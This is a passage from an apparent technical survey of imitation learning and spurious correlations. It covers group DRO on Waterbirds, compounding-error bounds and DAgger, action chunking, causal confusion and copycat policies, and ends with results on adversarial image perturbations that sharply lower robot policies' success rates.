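One remedy is to give all four groups equal weight in the loss. Each waterbird on land would then count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and the background-only rule would be right only half the time. Sagawa and colleagues used a related method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

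max over groups g of E[loss on examples from g]

Group DRO does little if a network can memorise its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. The researchers therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevented a perfect fit. With this penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 21.3% under ordinary training and 84.6% under group DRO.

Group DRO needs a background label as well as a bird label for every training image. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that the method failed to improve minority accuracy when only some of these labels were available. Reweighting can also be unstable. Hill and colleagues found that giving rare groups more weight, or sampling them more often, could make worst-group accuracy collapse during training on datasets of faces and online comments.

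### Retraining the last layer

If the internal features are good enough, only the last layer has to change. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network normally, then replaced its last layer with a new one fitted to a small dataset containing equal numbers of examples from each group. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. Only the small dataset needed group labels.

Some later studies reported gains from retraining without a balanced set, which would have removed the need for group labels. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the balance of the training and held-out data, and found that retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data was better balanced. One earlier success on Waterbirds had used images from the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. The method did not use group labels, but the people who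 built that set already knew which cue to balance.

Other methods guess which examples belong to minority groups. One gives more weight to held-out images on which the first network did badly, since these often show birds on the wrong background. Hill and colleagues attribute its success to the way this indirectly balances the groups. The guess can be wrong, because a network also does badly on mislabelled images, and Waterbirds contains some.

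Recent work has not removed the dependence on group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares its own method with eight others. Five use group labels for the training or validation images, and one of the remaining three is ordinary training.

Correct group labels are not always enough either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group without changing the group's definition. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods, and by about 34.7% for one that had been among the best on the original test. Last-layer retraining also did much worse after a similar change to a dataset of coloured digits. The paper's own method, which is designed for changes within groups, held up better. Several remedies therefore work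 less well under new conditions than their high scores on the original Waterbirds test suggest.

### Comparing environments

Invariance methods use data from several environments to find cues whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Suppose engineers record driving in two regions. The grass edge matches the driver's steering 99% of the time in one region and 80% in the other, while the bend of the road matches it equally well in both. The best weight for the grass edge differs between the regions, so a method that requires one set of weights to be best in both would discard the grass edge.

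The engineers must record which region each image came from, and the spurious correlation must differ between regions. If grass lined every road in both, nothing in the data would lead the method to favour the bend over the grass. Even with suitable labels, the early results were disappointing. Nagarajan and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which found that ordinary training on the pooled data might do as well as the specialised methods. Pomerleau could have recorded roads with and without verges, but he didn't learn that the grass mattered until his network had failed at the bridge.

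## How small errors accumulate when a cloned policy acts

Pomerleau's network failed at the bridge because the roadside changed. A policy can also reach situations its training data doesn't cover through its own mistakes, as when it drifts towards the kerb. Researchers call it compounding error when one such mistake leads to another, and several theorems describe how fast the losses can grow.

### The quadratic bound

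Suppose a run lasts T steps and the policy can lose at most one unit of reward per step. Let ε be its error rate on the demonstrator's situations, meaning the average chance per step that it chooses a different action from the demonstrator. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that such a policy can lose up to about εT² compared with the demonstrator. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate the result for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation. The proof takes three steps:

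1. Start the policy and the demonstrator in the same place, and let the same chance events happen to both. They visit the same situations until the policy's first mistake, so ε applies up to that point.
2. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is at most εT.
3. A run that contains a mistake loses at most T units, one for each step.

Multiplying εT by T gives the bound εT². With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, at most 10% of runs contain a mistake and each of those loses at most 100 units, so the expected loss is at most 10 units. If each mistake added one unit of loss and had no later effect, the expected loss would be εT, or 0.1 units.

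Ross and Bagnell used an environment with three states to show that losses can grow this fast. A simpler example has two states: a car is either on the road or on the verge, and it loses one unit for every step that ends on the verge. A wrong action on the road takes it onto the verge, and one correct action there would bring it back. The demonstrator never leaves the road, so the recordings contain no example of steering back.

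The table compares two cloned policies that both make a mistake on the road once in 1,000 steps. One happens to steer straight back from the verge, and the other keeps driving along it.

| Steps in the run | Expected loss, steers back | Expected loss, stays on the verge | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

Doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the loss for the policy that stays on the verge, because a longer run gives it more chances to make the first mistake and more time to accumulate loss afterwards. Both policies are right in 99.9% of the demonstrator's situations, so held-out accuracy could not be used to tell them apart.

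### DAgger

In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published an algorithm that collects the missing examples. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data and retrain the policy.
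5. Repeat from step 2.

Once the car has run onto the verge, the demonstrator labels that situation "steer back", and the next policy can learn to do so.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much loss a single wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Foster and colleagues call the largest such loss the recoverability parameter, μ. The policy's total loss is the sum of what each action in its run adds. A correct action adds nothing and a wrong one adds at most μ, so the total is at most μεT, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. In the example with the verge, μ is 1 and the bound for 100 steps is 0.1. If the road ran along a cliff, one wrong action could ruin the whole run, so μ would be as large as T and the bound would be quadratic again.

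The guarantee requires a demonstrator who can keep answering questions. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* that this is often too expensive or impossible for safety-critical systems. The half-trained policy also has to make its mistakes in either the real world or a simulator. Some variants need fewer labels, and other policies stop or ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar.

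Human-gated DAgger, a version designed to save effort, can still take a lot of work. A person marks the moment a run started to go wrong, and the demonstrator takes over from there. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a computer script as the demonstrator, so nobody had to perform the corrections. One person still had to annotate 1,500 failed episodes, because the researchers ran three rounds for each of ten combinations of settings. Each round added only 40 corrections to a policy's training data.

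### When longer runs need not be worse

An average error rate does not show how a policy's mistakes are distributed across runs. If a policy is wrong on one step in 1,000 and runs last 100 steps, it might make exactly one mistake in 10% of runs and none in the rest, or it might get every step wrong in 0.1% of runs and none wrong in the rest. The bound on the loss is 10 units in the first case and 0.1 in the second, because it depends on the chance that a run contains any mistake.

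Foster and colleagues showed that the logarithmic loss controls this chance directly. Summed over the steps of a recording, the loss equals, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so minimising it fits the policy to complete runs. The older analysis bounded the error per step and multiplied it by T to cover a mistake at any step. Fitting complete runs makes that multiplication unnecessary.

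If the policy comes from a finite set of N candidates, one of which is the demonstrator's own policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most

8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded runs and R is the most reward a whole run can earn. With a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.15R, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If a run can earn one unit on every step, R equals the number of steps, T, and the bound grows linearly with T rather than quadratically.

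Foster and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than this linear growth on every problem, even if it can question the demonstrator and mistakes are easy to correct. DAgger can still help on particular problems. In one of their examples, the demonstrator's first move is very complicated, but any mistake is easy to correct on the second move. DAgger quickly learns the correction, whereas cloning needs many recordings to learn the first move.

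The result depends on several assumptions:

- The set of candidates has to include the demonstrator's policy. If even the best candidate makes some errors, the loss from those errors can again grow with the square of T.
- The same network parameters have to serve every step. A policy with separate parameters for each step has more to learn in longer runs.
- The demonstrator has to act the same way whenever the situation is the same. If the demonstrator's choices vary and every step earns reward, the number of recordings needed can grow with T².

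People may well violate the first and third assumptions. If a driver reacts to a sound that the camera does not record, no policy that uses only the camera images can match the driver exactly.

In their experiments, Foster and colleagues avoided the first problem by using neural networks as demonstrators and giving the imitators the same design. They also scaled the rewards so that longer runs did not earn more. The imitators' losses did not grow noticeably with run length in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game *Beamrider*. But in a task that involved closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, losses did grow, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex demonstrator.

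### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A policy that outputs a steering angle will almost always be off by a fraction of a degree, whereas one that only chooses between left and right can match the demonstrator exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that such errors can grow exponentially, even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance normally die away.

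Their proof starts from two possible worlds in which the demonstrations look identical. The state has two parts, x and y, and in these demonstrations x is always zero. If nobody acts, both parts shrink towards zero in either world. In the first world this happens only because y pulls x back, but the demonstrator's recorded actions cancel the effect of y on x. A policy that copies them removes the pull as well. After that, any small deviation in x is multiplied at every step by a number that depends only on the world and on the policy's own correction, a:

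- in world 1, by 1.5 + a
- in world 2, by −0.875 + a

These numbers come from one setting of the paper's example. A deviation shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1.

| Policy's correction a | Multiplier in world 1 | Multiplier in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5, as world 1's demonstrator would apply | 0 | −2.375 |
| 0.875, as world 2's demonstrator would apply | 2.375 | 0 |
| None | 1.5 | −0.875 |
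| −0.3125, the best compromise | 1.1875 | −1.1875 |

Each demonstrator would remove a deviation in a single step, but neither ever has to, so the recordings contain no evidence of which correction is right. No single value of a works in both worlds, and even with the best compromise value, a deviation grows nearly a thousandfold in 40 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues extend this to a nonlinear system in which the policy always makes some small initial error. In the worst case, the error over a run of T steps is at least about 1.05^T times the error on the demonstrator's data. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The growth stops at a limit that depends on how smooth the policy is. The result applies to every algorithm that learns only from the recordings and produces a smooth, memoryless policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. If the system itself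 may be unstable, they prove a factor of 2^T for any kind of policy.

In their simulations of the stable system, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell as training continued, but its error during runs rose. Held-out error, the usual measure, can therefore be misleading. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because they left the system's natural stability intact.

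The two sets of theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions:

| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The policy can match them exactly | The policy can only come close |
| Measure of error | Chance of any mismatch during a run | Average distance between the actions |
| Policy | Any set that includes the demonstrator's | Smooth, with no memory |
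| Growth of loss with T | None if total reward is fixed, otherwise linear | Exponential in the worst case, up to a limit |

When an action is continuous, such as a steering angle, the policy's choice is almost certain to differ from the human's, even if only slightly. Foster and colleagues' bound still holds, but it only shows that the policy can't lose more than all the available reward. Rounding the angle to the nearest degree would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors could compound in the same way.

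Exponential growth is a worst case, and many continuous tasks will be easier. The simulated walker also had continuous actions, but its losses did not grow with the length of the run. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors stay under control if the learned policy keeps the system stable, though this is hard to ensure without knowing how the system responds. They also prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrator's states are spread out enough in every direction. A driver who wobbles a little and corrects may therefore provide better training data than one who drives perfectly.

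### Why predicting several actions at once helps

Most recent robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of perhaps 20 actions from one observation. The robot carries out some or all of these actions before the policy processes a new observation. This usually works much better than choosing one action at a time, which is surprising because the robot reacts more slowly.

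Action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions at once, is often said to help by reducing compounding error. A robot that decides every ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions, so it has fewer opportunities to go wrong. In a stable system, chunking also gives deviations time to die away before the policy reacts to them. Simchowitz and colleagues found that chunking avoided exponential growth in error in their simulations.

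In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested whether chunking helps because the policy makes fewer decisions. They compared chunking with a delayed policy, which decides at every step but uses an observation from several steps earlier. If the benefit came from making fewer decisions, the delayed policy should do no better than an ordinary one.

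| Success rate | One action at a time | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 simulated tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic, square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic, tool hanging | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

The delayed policy did much better than the ordinary one on all of these, and on Libero-90 it also beat chunking. Lazzati and colleagues explain part of this by compounding error. An earlier observation comes from a point when the robot had strayed less, so it looks more like the training data. For systems that change smoothly, they prove that a policy using only the current observation can have errors that grow as 2^T over T steps, while chunks or delays of k steps limit the growth to about (k + 1)^(T/k). With T = 100 and k = 10, this reduces the factor from about 10³⁰ to 10¹⁰, which is still too large to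 be a useful guarantee. Because the bound is the same for chunks and delays, making fewer decisions cannot account for the improvement.

Human habits explain another part. In the Libero-90 recordings, the observation from ten steps (half a second) earlier predicted a person's action better than the current observation did. For instance, people opening a drawer often paused after reaching the handle. The picture hardly changes during a pause, so a policy that uses only the current image can't measure how long the pause has lasted. A delayed policy's image can still show the approach to the handle, and the policy can time its next movement from that.

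A fixed delay did not fully match chunking on the Robomimic tasks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to an effect like averaging several models, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different delays. Choosing a delay at random at every step removed most of the difference. Random delays also matched or beat chunking in three tasks on a real robot arm, such as taking bread out of a toaster. All these experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60, delays no longer matched chunking.

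Zeng and colleagues give compounding error a smaller role. They kept the length of the predicted action sequence fixed and varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before the policy received a new observation. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best in all four simulated tasks. With scripted demonstrators that reacted only to what the policy could also observe, it was best to observe again after every action, or nearly so. When the researchers added pauses and repeated alignment movements to one script, carrying out more actions between observations became useful again.

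They then tried to reduce compounding error directly in a task where a robot screws a leg into a table top. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless script, carrying out four actions at a time worked best. With 200 or more, the advantage disappeared. After three rounds of human-gated DAgger, policies trained on the memoryless script did slightly better when they looked more often. DAgger made no clear difference for policies trained on the script with pauses. Compounding error therefore seems to matter most when data is scarce. This fits the findings of Lazzati and colleagues, who used only 50 demonstrations per task on Libero-90 and on the real arm.

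If the main problem is missing memory, giving the policy more past images should make long chunks unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues tested this on a real robot that had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle. With two images of history, the robot succeeded in 50% of trials when it carried out two actions at a time and 75% when it carried out eight. With eight images, it succeeded in 90% of trials with two actions at a time and 60% with eight. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but a second real task and the simulations showed the same pattern.

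Lazzati and colleagues report that policies using longer histories usually do badly, and Zeng and colleagues found that performance fell again once the history became too long for the amount of data. One risk of longer histories is causal confusion, in which the policy treats a correlate of the demonstrator's action as its cause. Researchers dispute whether this is more than the usual shift away from the demonstrator's situations.

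The question is not settled. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thomas Zhang, Simchowitz and others in which long sequences still helped on the tool-hanging task, even though the demonstrator had no memory and the policy could observe everything relevant. They suggest that the study may have used too little data, or that its demonstrator caused the result. The demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs may have made its behaviour look as if it depended on memory.

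### What happens after the first mistake

The εT² bound allows for the worst possible result after a mistake, because its proof multiplies the chance of a mistake by all the reward a run can lose. Foster and colleagues' proof does the same, with R as the maximum loss. Neither proof uses any information about how the policy behaves in unfamiliar situations, so neither shows whether a car on the verge will steer back. In the first example, the bound over 100 steps was 10 for both policies, but the policy that steered back had a loss of 0.1 and the one that did not had a loss of 4.9.

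DAgger's bound depends on the error rate in situations the policy reaches, but only because the demonstrator has labelled them. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the policy is smooth, so its actions can't change abruptly just outside the demonstrator's states. Smoothness still doesn't determine the correction, and in their example the two demonstrators would steer in opposite directions.

A network's behaviour outside its training data depends on the cues it has learned to use. A policy that steers by the bend of the road might bring the car back from the verge, while one that steers by the edge of the grass might follow that edge away from the road. Both could have the same error rate ε on the demonstrator's recordings.

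The bounds also apply only to lost reward. If the reward depends only on staying on the road, a car that stops on the verge loses as much as one that drives along it at full speed.

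## Mistaking the demonstrator's reasons

Giving a policy more information can make it worse at its task. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies trained on the same recordings. One receives an image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is a result of braking, not a reason for it.

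This is causal confusion, in which the imitator treats a correlate of the demonstrator's action as its cause. Unlike the grass beside Pomerleau's roads, the brake light stops being useful as soon as the policy takes over, because the policy's own braking now controls it.

### Observing a cue and setting it

De Haan and colleagues draw the causes as a graph, with arrows from the previous situation and the previous action to everything the camera now records, including a pedestrian in the road and the brake light. The pedestrian has an arrow to the driver's next action, but the light does not. The light still predicts that action, because it comes on when the driver brakes for a pedestrian, who is probably still in the road a moment later.

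Suppose the driver brakes on 20% of all steps, and that after a step with braking there is a 95% chance of braking on the next one. Braking must then begin on 1.25% of the remaining steps. If the light shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier, the recordings give

- P(brake | light on) = 0.95
- P(brake | light off) = 0.0125

Now suppose somebody rewires the light and switches it at random. The driver ignores it, so

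- P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake | do(light off)) = 0.20

The notation do(…) means that somebody has set the cue instead of observing it, which removes every arrow leading into it.

A rule that brakes exactly when the light is on agrees with the driver on 98% of the recorded steps. When the rule drives the car and sets off without braking, the light stays off, so the rule never brakes. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that correctly predicts the driver's response to every such intervention must have the right causal graph.

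### Better predictions, worse driving

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained policies to imitate programs that had learned five tasks by reinforcement learning. The tasks were driving a car out of a valley (MountainCar), controlling a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games *Pong*, *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. They compared two policies in each task. In MountainCar and Hopper, one policy received the demonstrator's previous action as an extra numerical input, while the other received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, one policy saw the previous action as a symbol printed on the game screen, while the other saw the ordinary screen.

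All the policies predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the policies without the extra input approached the demonstrator's score, while those with it needed far more data or never caught up. In *Pong*, the policy with the extra input had a lower loss on held-out data but a lower score in the game.

The researchers deliberately added the misleading cue in these tests. For a more natural case, they reproduced results from Dequan Wang and others, who trained two driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Both used an overhead view, and one also received the car's recent path.

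| | Held-out perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The policy with history predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied a lot (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without), so the distances are the stronger evidence. The comparison does not show which part of the history made the policy drive worse.

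### Searching for the right cues

If the input has n variables, the demonstrator's reasons could be any of 2ⁿ subsets of them. De Haan and colleagues train one network to handle every subset, by hiding a random selection of variables at each training step and giving the network a list of what remains. They then look for the right subset in one of two ways:

- They find situations in which policies using different subsets disagree, and ask the demonstrator what to do there.
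- They run policies with different subsets and compare the total reward each one earns.

A linear regression estimates how much each variable helps, so they don't have to try every subset.

On MountainCar and Hopper, comparing rewards identified the right variables within tens of runs. Asking the demonstrator also worked, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to do as well. On the Atari games, only comparing rewards worked. Unlike plain cloning, the method therefore needs either a reward or a demonstrator who can answer questions.

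Statistical tests on the recordings could not replace these experiments. In MountainCar, the misleading variable shared 0.65 bits of information with the demonstrator's action, while the two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71. Once the researchers accounted for the previous situation and action, all three values fell below 0.03 bits, because that previous situation and action almost completely determined what came next.

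*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the reward-based search to a simulated robot that passes a red cube from one arm to the other. Six irrelevant cubes stood in fixed places during training. Removing them cut an ordinary policy's success rate from 89% to 23%, but cut the success rate of a policy with the search only from 96% to 82%. With a random subset of image features instead of the best subset, the success rate was 48%, so part of the benefit seems to come from hiding features during training.

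Varying the number, position and colour of the extra cubes in the demonstrations raised success to 91%, but this required new demonstrations. Success rose only to 34% when every training scene still contained six extra cubes.

### Inertia and copycat policies

A car's own speed can mislead a policy in the same way as the brake light. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) included speed as an input because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stayed stopped at the next step, so low speed predicted no acceleration. When the cloned policy drove, the car stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which the researchers call the inertia problem.

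To remedy this, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and clear road. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a later system with a separate training signal for stopping and going. This almost eliminated timeouts, but a few cars still got stuck at traffic lights. In busier scenes, other vehicles' movement could prompt a stalled car to start.

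Leaving speed out does not solve the problem if the policy receives several images, because two consecutive images can reveal the previous action. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 60 steps and then accelerates for 40. A rule that repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the light turns green, but a car that follows it never leaves the light. Wen, Lin and colleagues call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They expect it when the demonstrator's actions rarely change and the policy can easily recover past actions from its input. Wen and colleagues point out that De Haan and colleagues' experiments were all of this kind.

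One test for copying used a separate network, trained to predict each action from the nine before it. If policies copy, their actions should be easier to predict than the demonstrator's. They were in all six simulated movement tasks, and on Hopper the prediction error was only about an eighth as large. The policies with the greatest increase in predictability also tended to score worst. One simulated walker fell because its right knee stayed extended, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move.

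As a remedy, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to prevent this. The previous and current actions are usually the same, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove most of the information about the current one. They therefore gave the second network the current action too, so that the policy had to remove only the information about the previous action that the current one didn't already provide. This improved performance substantially without new demonstrations or practice runs.

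Memory does not always lead to copying, as the robot with the pill bottle showed.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) attributes these failures to covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs, and argues that they have nothing to do with causality. The policy's own actions produce the shift. For example, if the policy brakes by mistake, the brake indicator light turns on, and the light leads the policy to brake more.

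They argue that a common cause misleads a learner only if it is hidden. If the input contains everything the demonstrator used, the probability of an action given the whole input is the same whether somebody sets that input or observes it. In the braking example, the light adds no information once the policy can also see the pedestrian. With unlimited data covering every combination of pedestrian and light, a flexible enough network would learn to ignore the light. On this view, a policy relies on the light because it has too little data or cannot represent the driver's rule.

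Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning from 25 recorded runs came within the demonstrator's margin of error on nearly all of seven standard control tasks. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues and others had reported poor cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. These results weaken the evidence from the 2019 control tasks but do not explain why history made the driving policy worse.

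The dispute matters mainly because it affects the choice of remedy. Suppose the policy never reaches any situation more than C times as often as the demonstrator does. Spencer and colleagues prove that its loss is then at most

C × μ × ε × T

where μ is the recoverability parameter from DAgger's guarantee, and ε and T are as in the quadratic bound. With C = 5, μ = 1, ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 0.5 units, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound. A simulator can reduce the loss further without any new answers from the demonstrator. Engineers run the policy in it, find out which situations the policy reaches most often, and give the matching recordings more weight in training. If the demonstrator never visited those situations, there are no recordings to reweight, and somebody has to supply new ones.

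Which account fits best depends on the data. In the numerical example, the driver begins braking on 1% of steps and stops braking on another 1%. Those steps show whether the driver is responding to the pedestrian or the light, so more driving data would provide more of the evidence the policy needs. The six cubes in Chen and colleagues' training scenes never moved, so no number of similar recordings could have shown that they were irrelevant. Showing that required moving the cubes or testing the policy without some of its features.

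### When the demonstrator has hidden information

Both sides agree that a hidden cause is a different problem, and that unlimited data would not solve it. Suppose there is a prize behind one of two doors and a frog behind the other. The demonstrator knows which door hides the prize and always opens it, but the recordings show only which door they opened and what was behind it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this example with boxes instead of doors.

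A model that has learned the recordings perfectly gives each door a probability of 50%, so an imitator that acts on its predictions has to guess. Say it opens door 1. In the recordings, an open door 1 always meant that the prize was there. If the model treats its own guess in the same way, then

P(prize at 1 | opened 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model now predicts the prize with certainty, whichever door it chose. But the guess did not depend on where the prize was, so it provides no evidence. The correct calculation treats the action as something set from outside and leaves out the demonstrator's probability of choosing it:

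P(prize at 1 | do(open 1)) = ½

Over many steps, this mistake can prevent the imitator from learning from experience. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. One machine paid out 75% of the time and the other four 25%. The demonstrator knew which machine was best and chose it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and gets nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%, but it rises to 33% if the imitator counts its own choice as evidence. The choice multiplies the odds in favour of machine 3 by six and the failure divides them by three, so every failed attempt doubles the odds. In one of the published runs, an imitator of this kind chose the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20. Imitators that treated their choices as interventions tried several machines and moved towards the best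 one in all three runs.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) found in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that a small change in the reliability of the demonstrator or the feedback could determine whether a cloned policy eventually matched the demonstrator. In one setting, the demonstrator chose correctly 80% of the time and the feedback was right 70% of the time. The cloned policy's own choice counted as 16-to-1 evidence for an option, while negative feedback counted as only 7-to-3 evidence against it. After 2,000 steps, the policy was still repeating its first guess and was right about a fifth of the time. Policies that learned from their own runs matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback carried any information.

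DAgger is usually used to correct prediction errors, which shrink as the policy improves. Ortega and colleagues show that when the demonstrator has information the policy lacks, the bias remains even if the policy predicts the recordings perfectly. Their remedy is to let the policy act during training and then have the demonstrator reveal what they would have done. Recordings alone cannot provide these corrections, because once the policy departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would happen next.

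The problem is small when the observations soon reveal the hidden fact. Swamy and colleagues give guarantees that hold only if this happens and early mistakes are recoverable. They argue that methods using only recordings, including Wen and colleagues' remedy for copying, can't offer comparable guarantees.

### Recovering hidden causes from noisy records

If the recordings contain imperfect measurements of the hidden cause, stronger assumptions can partly replace interaction. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider a doctor whose decision depends on the patient's current state s and an earlier condition u, which is recorded inaccurately. A cloned policy that uses only s chooses the doctor's most common action among patients in that state, so it weights each condition by P(u | s), its share among those patients. Bo and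 Ghassami's policy weights each condition by P(u), its share among all patients, as if the state had been set rather than observed.

They prove that one can identify this policy from recordings if the previous state and the noisy measurement together carry enough information about u. They tested their method on vital signs from intensive-care records, but simulated the doctor's decisions because the records did not include treatments. The method made fewer errors than cloning when the mix of patients or the quality of the measurements changed.

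The method gains this stability by giving up useful information. Suppose the doctor treats only patients with high lactate, a substance in the blood that can indicate poor circulation. Suppose also that 30% of all patients have high lactate, but 80% of those with low blood pressure do. Cloning from blood pressure alone recommends treatment when pressure is low and agrees with the doctor on 80% of those patients. The causal policy recommends no treatment for them and agrees on 20%. The causal policy would be better only if the link between blood pressure and lactate changed enough after training.

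### Learning from corrections

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found causal confusion in a different setup, where a trained robot policy is left unchanged and a small added network learns corrections whenever a human operator takes over. The training target is the operator's action minus the original policy's action. If the small network receives the original policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action and generate the operator's entire action itself. The researchers prove that this is equivalent to ordinary behaviour cloning, so the small network has to learn the whole task from a few corrections.

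The original policy, π0.5, succeeded 57.5% of the time at placing a soft pad on a target in simulation. Corrections raised this to 95% when the small network did not receive the original action as input, but lowered it to 40% when it did. On a real robot inserting plugs into sockets, two hours of human corrections without that input raised success from 10% to 53.3%. Retraining the whole policy on the same amount of human work reached only 20%.

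The proof shows that the small network has to learn the operator's full action, but it doesn't rule out the network learning that action well. The network might do so with many more corrections, so this failure also fits Spencer and colleagues' emphasis on limited data.

### Asking people what mattered

A demonstrator can also explain their reasons while recording. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a person teaching a robot to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl. The movements alone don't show whether the robot should reach for the cup or for the place next to the bowl, so the person attaches a physical marker to the cup and says "pick up the cup" while demonstrating.

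The markers give the positions of important objects, and software uses the spoken words to black out everything else in the image. A policy learns from these masked images. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot no longer needs markers or instructions after training.

In simulation, the researchers trained robots to pick up a red block from the left or right side of a table and tested them across the whole table, including the middle. Their method did much better than plain cloning and four other approaches. One of those approaches was given the exact outlines of several objects, including the block, but still had to learn which ones mattered. In a study with human teachers, marking and describing objects reduced the total time needed to train the robot and improved its performance in new scenes.

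The method relies on teachers to identify everything relevant to the task, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people use some visual cues subconsciously. If a teacher uses such a cue without marking or mentioning it, the mask removes it from the policy's training images.

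## Brittle cues in robot policies trained on demonstrations

A useful feature is defined the same way for robot policies as for image classifiers, except that the label is the action a person took. Any feature of the camera image that correlates with that action is useful for predicting it. As someone steers a robot arm towards a cup, the cup grows larger in the wrist camera's image and the arm's shadow moves across the table. Both predict the next movement even if the operator watched neither, so a cloned policy may learn to use them, along with non-robust features too faint for anyone to notice.

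Vulnerability is harder to measure in a policy than in a classifier, because a robot may still complete the task after a slightly wrong movement. Researchers usually report the success rate over whole runs, which depends on the task's tolerance for error as well as on the policy.

### Small changes to camera images

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested five behaviour-cloning algorithms on three simulated tasks. For each trained policy, they computed one fixed pattern and added it to every camera image during a run, changing each colour value by at most 16 of 256 levels. The table shows success rates without and with the pattern.

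| Algorithm | Lifting a cube | Moving a can | Fitting a square nut on a rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM (has a memory) | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit cloning (scores candidate actions) | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
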